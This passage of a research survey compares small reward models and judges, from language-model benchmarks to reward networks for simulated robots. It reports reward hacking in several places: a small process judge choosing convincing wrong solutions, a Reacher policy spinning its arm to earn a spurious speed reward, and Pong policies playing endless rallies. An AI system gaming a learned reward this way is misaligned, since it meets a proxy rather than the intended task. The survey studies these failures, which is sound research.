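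Small reward models with similar RewardBench scores can differ widely on other benchmarks. InternLM2-1.8B scores 82.0% on RewardBench, 3 points below Skywork's 0.6-billion-parameter model. On the part of PPE with checkable answers, InternLM2-1.8B scores 53.6%, close to guessing, while Skywork's model scores 68.3%. On RewardBench 2, they score 39.0% and 61.3%, respectively.

Most RewardBench 2 questions require finding the one good answer among four, so guessing gives 25%. On questions with several right answers, a judge must score every right answer above the wrong ones, without large gaps among the right answers. Skywork's smallest model did this on 34.0% of these questions, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen on 72.9%. Their scores were closer on mathematics, at 71.6% and 77.0%. The larger model's average was 17 points higher on RewardBench 2 but only 8.5 points higher on RewardBench, where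 it had little room left to improve.

The hard pairs in RM-Bench contrast a correct answer with a wrong one that looks more polished. The 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 90.3% on easy pairs, where the correct answer is the more polished one, but 54.8% on hard pairs. Miao and colleagues' Phi model scored 79.1% and 34.7%, so on hard pairs it usually chose the more polished wrong answer. Miao and colleagues then replaced the Phi model's score head with a more elaborate one that combines several summaries of the answer. The model's overall score rose from 58.0% to 59.8%, but its score on hard pairs fell to 21.1%, so a small judge's average can improve while its bias toward style gets stronger.

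*JudgeBench* (2024) has only 350 pairs, so a score near 70% has a margin of error of about 5 points. That is large enough to explain why Skywork's 4-billion-parameter Qwen did worse than its 1.7-billion-parameter one. The scoring rule also depends on the kind of judge. A judge that reads both answers together sees each pair in both orders and must choose correctly both times, so guessing gives about 25%. A reward model scores each answer alone, so order doesn't matter and guessing gives 50%. JudgeLM-7B and Prometheus2-7B, which earlier teams had fine-tuned to write verdicts, scored 25.1% and 34.9%. The reward model InternLM2-7B scored 59.4%. All three did poorly, and JudgeLM-7B did no better than guessing.

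*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal questions, with labels that people verified against detailed grading criteria. Skywork's Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters scored 71.4% and 70.9% respectively, although the larger one led by almost 9 points on the seven general tests. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen scored 78.1%. Qwen's stronger Chinese may explain its advantage over Llama, but not why the larger Llama was no better than the smaller one. Perhaps the larger Llama had learned more about the kinds of pairs that general tests contain, or perhaps neither knew enough Chinese law for size to help.

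Training on legal pairs didn't reliably improve accuracy. Qwen3-8B scored 75.7% when simply asked for a verdict, but 73.0% after training with a score head on 39,000 legal pairs. The older Qwen2.5-7B rose from 65.8% to 72.6% with the same training. Adding a score head seems to help most when the starting model is a poor judge, and it may remove some of a better model's existing ability.

### Choosing among many answers

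A judge's mistakes matter more when it chooses among more answers. Skywork's smallest model scored 68.8% on the best-of-n part of RMB, above GPT-4o's 66.1%, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 82.5%. On five sets of checkable questions, every model in the series generally chose better answers as n grew, except the 1.7-billion-parameter model on graduate-level science questions.

Scores on some of the harder tests do predict gains from best-of-n. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models with higher scores on its pairs brought larger gains in code and mathematics for a 13-billion-parameter policy. Huang, Zhou and colleagues had ten judges choose among four answers from Qwen3-4B to each legal question, and the judges who scored higher on the legal pairs generally chose better answers. But the two sets had only 50 questions each, and the differences were small. The policy scored 51.0%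 without a judge, 51.3% with Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama and 54.3% with the best judge, Claude Opus 4.5.

These predictions are less reliable for reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists six 8-billion-parameter reward models that scored from 59.9 to 68.7 on the new test, yet the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.4. Other reward models did well on the test and in best-of-n but produced worse policies, because they started from a different network than the policy or trained on unfamiliar prompts.

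RewardBench can be even more misleading here. The Skywork team trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of several reward models. The policy initially averaged 33.2 on four chat tests. Training with an older 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, which scored 93.1% on RewardBench, lowered the average to 31.6. Training with the new 4-billion-parameter model, which scored almost the same (93.4%), raised it to 38.2. The published comparison doesn't include the models below 4 billion parameters.

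Process reward models offer a closer look at small judges under best-of-n. They score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer, and they usually learn from labels on single steps rather than from preference pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, had a 7-billion-parameter policy solve mathematics problems, then complete each partial solution 16 times to see how often it reached the right answer. If a share p of the completions succeeded, the step's label was

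(1/η) ln(1 − p + p·e^η).

With η = 2 and half the completions successful, the label is 0.72. A very small η makes the label equal to p, while a very large η gives nearly the maximum label to any step from which a right answer is possible. At test time, a solution received the score of its lowest-scoring step.

The policy solved 29.4% of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, with one attempt per problem. The table shows its accuracy, averaged over five runs, when a reward model chose among several attempts.

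| Attempts per problem | 1-billion-parameter judge | 3-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| 8 | 34.2% | 37.7% |
| 16 | 37.0% | 38.9% |
| 32 | 36.4% | 40.8% |
| 64 | 36.3% | 41.9% |

Zhang and colleagues describe severe reward hacking in the smaller judge and a drop of about 2% between 16 and 64 attempts, but their figures show a drop of 0.7 points, which is within the variation between runs. Still, a set of 64 attempts contains more correct solutions than a set of 16, so a judge that gains nothing from the extra attempts must be choosing more of the convincing wrong ones. The 3-billion-parameter judge kept improving, and Zhang and colleagues describe its MATH results as competitive with those of their 8-billion-parameter judge.

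This looks like a minimum size between 1 and 3 billion parameters, but only for this combination of judge, policy and problems. On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, the smaller judge raised accuracy from 78.1% to 84.0% with 64 attempts. An 8-billion-parameter judge also stopped improving when choosing among solutions from a stronger policy, scoring 70.4% with both 8 and 64 attempts. That judge had learned from a weaker policy's solutions, so its errors may have come from unfamiliar material rather than its size.

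### Small judges that reason before the verdict

A score head judges in a single pass through the network, whereas a judge that generates text can write out its reasoning first, which gives a small network more computation for each decision. Several teams have trained such judges with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples several written judgements of the same pair and raises the probability of those that earn more than the group's average reward.

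*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. A judgement earned up to 1 point for correct formatting and 2 for preferring the right answer, with smaller bonuses for scores close to GPT-4's and for a wide enough gap between the two answers' scores. Choosing the wrong answer lost 1.5 points. The table compares the results on PandaLM, a test with about 1,000 human-labelled pairs.

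| Agreement with people | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No training as a judge | 68.5% | 64.0% |
| Supervised training on labelled judgements | 70.6% | 73.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 77.7% | 78.3% |

The 3-billion-parameter judge scored 7 points higher when it learned to reason than with supervised training, which almost closed its gap with the larger judge. Longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the gain. When Chen and colleagues added a small reward for writing more than 120 tokens, the larger judge's F1 score, which balances missed and false verdicts, fell by almost 4 points.

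The smallest judge for which this kind of training worked had 0.6 billion parameters, in Raychev and colleagues' experiments on judging stories. At every size, the trained judges did much better than untrained ones. The reasoning judges also did better than judges that answered directly, but reasoning may not explain the whole difference, since only the reasoning judges were trained with reinforcement learning.

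The training method made a large difference at 4 billion parameters. An untrained judge that reasoned matched 60.0% of the gold model's labels. Training it to imitate a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning raised agreement to 64.7%, while GRPO raised it to 83.2%. Someone who had tried only imitation might have concluded that the network was too small to reason about stories.

The gain in accuracy didn't last when this judge trained a policy of the same size. The policy's rating under the gold model rose to 803 and then fell to 501. At the same point, a policy trained with an untrained reasoning judge had a rating of 542.

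Small reasoning judges are still limited on harder questions. *J1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama models to reason, and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 42.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 60.0% for the 70-billion-parameter version. *J4R* (2025) reached 56.9% with 7 billion parameters by treating the two orders of a pair as the same problem during training, compared with 52.0% for ordinary GRPO. If these scores count a judge as correct only when it is right in both orders, all of them are well above guessing, and none can be compared directly with Skywork's.

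Newer general models may not need training as judges. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B with up to 4,000 tokens per judgement, and it scored 84.0% on JudgeBench, about the same as GPT-5.6 without reasoning. Each pair appeared in only one order, so guessing would score 50%, as it would for a reward model. Skywork's reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored between 69.5% and 80.0% on the same test after training on 26 million preference pairs. But Qwen3.5-4B is also a newer network. On 63% of the pairs, it reached the token limit before it finished reasoning, and the experimenters had to make it answer early.

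Writing thousands of tokens takes far more computation than producing a single score, but other ways of improving a prompted judge can also take a lot. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested Qwen3 judges of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and found that adding seven worked examples to the prompt used more than eight times the computation for little extra accuracy, and that reasoning was a more efficient use of computation.

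Reasoning helped much less on the Chinese legal pairs. It raised Qwen3-4B from 73.1% to 74.9% and lowered Qwen3-8B from 76.6% to 75.7%, perhaps because reasoning can't supply a legal rule that the network hasn't learned. Qwen3-0.6B scored only 55.4% even with reasoning. It wasn't trained as a judge, and Raychev and colleagues tested their trained judges of that size only on stories, so it is unclear whether such a small network can learn to reason about answers that depend on specialised knowledge.

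## Very small reward networks for simulated robots and games

The reward models in the earlier sections take text as input, and nearly all of them began as pretrained language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had already used the same pairwise loss to train reward networks for simulated robots and games. These networks started from random weights, and the smallest had about 5,000 parameters. Their success suggests that learning a preference does not require some fixed number of parameters.

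### Learning from short clips

A contractor watched two clips of a robot or game, each lasting one to two seconds, and chose the one in which better things happened. The reward network scored every moment of a clip, and the sum of those scores was the clip's score. While the network learned from the contractor's choices, a policy trained on the network's scores and produced new clips to compare.

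On eight robot tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so all 700 took less than an hour. With 900 comparisons, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward. Each of the seven Atari games used 5,500 comparisons.

To allow for labeller error, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of the recorded choice becomes

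0.05 + 0.9σ(d),

which never falls below 5%, so no single pair can have a loss above −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. At a margin of −8, the ordinary pairwise loss is 8.0 and its slope has a size of almost 1. With the allowance, the loss is 2.99 and the slope 0.006, so a careless answer on an obvious pair has almost no influence.

The results on Atari were mixed. In Qbert, the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. The reward network's size is unlikely to be the reason, because with simulated labels instead of human ones, the same network eventually produced a policy that scored almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert are hard for people to judge. In Breakout and Space Invaders, even policies trained with simulated labels never scored as well as those trained on the true reward. A larger network might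 have helped, but the team didn't vary the network's size.

### Why 5,000 parameters can be enough

The robot network has two hidden layers of 64 units each, so its size depends on the number of inputs. For Reacher, a two-jointed arm that has to touch a target, Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, list 13 inputs. Counting weights and offsets gives

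- first layer: 13 × 64 + 64 = 896
- second layer: 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160
- output: 64 + 1 = 65

or 5,121 parameters in total. A robot with 100 inputs would need 10,689. The smallest language reward models in the experiments with simulated labellers had about 230 times as many parameters as the Reacher network, even without their embedding tables, and the apparent floor near 3 million is almost 600 times as high. The Atari network, which reads four small images at a time, has about 65,000 parameters, or 215,000 if its layers pad the edges of the images.

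So parameter count alone doesn't determine whether a reward network is too small. The robot network can be so small because its inputs already include the quantities the reward depends on. Reacher's inputs, for example, include the distance from fingertip to target along each axis, and the task is to make that distance small. Christiano and colleagues note that the true rewards in all eight robot tasks are second-degree polynomials of the inputs. With 13 inputs, such a polynomial has 104 coefficients, not counting the constant, which cancels in a comparison. The network has about 50 times that many parameters.

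A language model has to estimate whether a summary is accurate from hundreds of tokens, because no single token measures it. The model learns how to do this in pretraining, so the part that turns its hidden state into a score can be small. A score head on a hidden state of 2,048 numbers has 2,049 parameters, fewer than half as many as the Reacher network.

The choice of inputs can greatly affect how well a reward network works. In one of Tien and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm had to scratch an itch, which meant touching the right place, moving a little between touches and not pressing too hard. The reward network received all the measurements needed to detect a successful scratch, but the resulting policies could not scratch, even with more comparisons or a larger network. Performance rose sharply when the team added one input that marked a successful scratch.

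*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) varied network size, though its reward network learned from expert demonstrations instead of comparisons. Halving the width of the reward network's two layers lowered the policy's score by 1.4%, and removing one layer lowered it by 1.1%. Shrinking the policy network lowered the score much more.

### The case of known features

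Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed the simplest version of this situation. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Fitting the weights to n comparisons then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ C √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n).

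The error is the root-mean-square difference between the learned and true score margins on the compared pairs. C is larger when scores can be more extreme, because a nearly certain choice gives little information about the exact margin. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and a reward with ten times as many features needs about ten times as many comparisons for the same error. If 700 comparisons are enough for the 104 terms of the Reacher polynomial, 2,048 features would need about 13,800 at the same ratio of comparisons to features.

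A reward model can have a small error on the compared pairs and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose a robot's reward depends on speed and height, and the compared clips typically differ by 1 in speed but only 0.1 in height. An error of 0.1 in the predicted reward difference between two clips could then come from a mistake of 0.1 in the weight on speed or a mistake of 1 in the weight on height. If the policy learned to jump, its height would change by much more than 0.1, and the mistake in the height weight would cause a much larger error in its reward.

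The coverage condition rules this out. It requires the size of

Σ^(−½) × (average features of the best policy)

to stay bounded, where Σ is the matrix of average products of the feature differences in the data. If the best policy has an average of 1 on both features and the two differences are uncorrelated, this size is about 10 in the example. It would be 1.4 if the clips had differed as much in height as in speed.

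A policy that simply picks the highest-scoring action can fail even when the data cover the best policy well. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four actions in which this rule loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the data contain. A pessimistic rule, which marks down actions that the data cover poorly, avoids the problem. The cautious ways of combining ensemble scores for language models use a similar idea.

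The result doesn't cover how a network finds its features, because Zhu and colleagues hold them fixed to simplify the analysis. InstructGPT's training could change the whole network. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-layer network that must first find the one direction in its input that the reward depends on. The number of examples this takes grows as a power of the input's dimension, and the exponent depends on the shape of the reward function. Because the network learns from noisy numerical rewards rather than comparisons, the result doesn't directly give the number of comparisons needed.

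The bound also assumes that the formula for people's choices is right. Under the usual formula for robot tasks, people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple counterexample. If a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches its goal, two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it have the same sum, but people will probably prefer the first. The paper also proves that in some settings, such as clips of a single step, even unlimited comparisons generated by the sum formula can't identify a reward with the right best policies. A larger network wouldn't help in those settings, because the comparisons lack the necessary information.

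### Learning the features before asking for labels

A robot can also learn useful features without labels, much as a language model does in pretraining. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, 2026) trained a network on unlabelled recordings of behaviour to predict which situations tend to follow from which actions. They then needed preferences only to fit a vector of a few hundred numbers that specifies the task. This is close to the linear case above, except that the features are learned instead of known in advance.

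On four tasks with a four-legged robot and 2,000 simulated preferences, this method averaged 663 points with the features frozen and 847 when the features were also trained on the preferences. The best earlier method scored 631. Cutting the 2,000 preferences to 200 lowered the full method's performance by only about 10%. Under the square-root rule, the error in the margins could roughly triple with that cut, but a policy can tolerate some error if the best actions still score highest.

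The method depends on what the recordings cover. In a task where a point has to move to one of four corners, frozen features scored 69 on average, compared with 338 for the best earlier method. Adjusting the features raised the average to 571, but the score for the bottom right corner was only 6. Yang and colleagues explain that the recordings rarely covered some regions.

### A maze with 100 preferences

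In *Argumentative Reward Learning*, Ward, Belardinelli and Toni (2022) generated 100 random 20-step paths through a maze, asked a person to compare pairs of them, and trained a reward network on the answers. With only 100 comparisons, the network ranked 79.8% of test pairs correctly, but it had overfitted and gave high rewards for moving down near the starting point. The policy trained on it learned only to move down.

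Ward and colleagues also tried to get more training pairs from the same human answers. They grouped paths that stayed close together at every step. If the person mostly preferred one group to another, they assumed that every path in the first group was better than every path in the second. This turned 100 or 200 human answers into 4,115 training pairs. The table shows the distance to the goal after 15 minutes of policy training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

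| Source of the reward | Test accuracy | Distance to goal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human preferences | 79.8% | 0.97 |
| 100 human preferences, extended to 4,115 | 84.7% | 0.69 |
| 200 human preferences | 89.6% | 0.93 |
| 200 human preferences, extended to 4,115 | 89.3% | 0.50 |
| 4,115 simulated preferences | 89.5% | 0.84 |
| True reward | – | 0.65 |

Three of the reward networks have almost the same accuracy, but their policies ended at very different distances from the goal. Distance is an imperfect measure because a path through a maze sometimes has to lead away from the goal first. Ward and colleagues trained only one reward network per row, so another seed might change the order.

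Collecting comparisons in rounds, each on paths that continued from the previous round, reached a distance of 0.76 with only 131 human preferences. This was better than the result from 200 preferences about random paths, also without extending the preferences. Extending the preferences worsened the distance of the version collected in rounds to 0.97.

### Larger networks and irrelevant inputs

When labels are scarce, a larger network can make overfitting worse. Tien and colleagues tried several network sizes on Reacher and on a task in which a robot feeds a person. With 780 comparisons, larger networks led to worse policies. With 52,326 comparisons, performance rose steadily with size on the feeding task, but on Reacher it rose at first and then fell below that of the smallest network. The larger dataset is less varied than it sounds, because it pairs just 324 recordings in every possible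 way.

High accuracy didn't prevent failure here either. A Reacher network of about 10,000 parameters, trained on all 52,326 comparisons, ranked 96.6% of test pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it reached the target only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. Eight of the network's 13 inputs have no effect on the true reward, but one of these, the speed of a joint, happened to be slightly higher in the better recordings. The network learned to give a small reward for speed, and the policy earned that reward by folding up the arm and spinning it far faster than in any recording. Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved the policy.

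### When the policy changes the data

Christiano and colleagues succeeded on Reacher with 700 comparisons, about one seventy-fifth as many as Tien and colleagues used. One likely reason is that they kept collecting comparisons as the policy changed. If a policy starts to spin, people soon see clips of spinning and mark them as worse. Tien and colleagues finalized their main datasets before any policy training. The two teams also used different training algorithms and slightly different versions of the task, so the timing of the labels may not fully explain the difference in results.

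Christiano and colleagues tested whether the timing of comparisons matters by collecting them all at the start of training, and the policies did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they played endless rallies.

When labels are collected throughout training, each change in the reward changes the policy, which changes the next clips to be labelled. Training on learned rewards was less stable than training on the true reward, even where the average result was similar. On Atari, the team trained the reward network only on the latest 3,000 labels so that it gave enough weight to new behaviour.

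A reward network can also guide one policy well but be useless for training another. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, froze finished reward networks and used them to train new policies from scratch. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of labelling while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Longer training improved the original policy but made the new ones worse. They suggest that a skilled policy produces mostly good clips, so the network learns little about the clumsy behaviour that every new policy starts with.

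*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applied the same test to reward functions that it had corrected with feedback. New policies did almost as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose simulation, performance fell when the new policy trained for much longer than the policy used during the correction.
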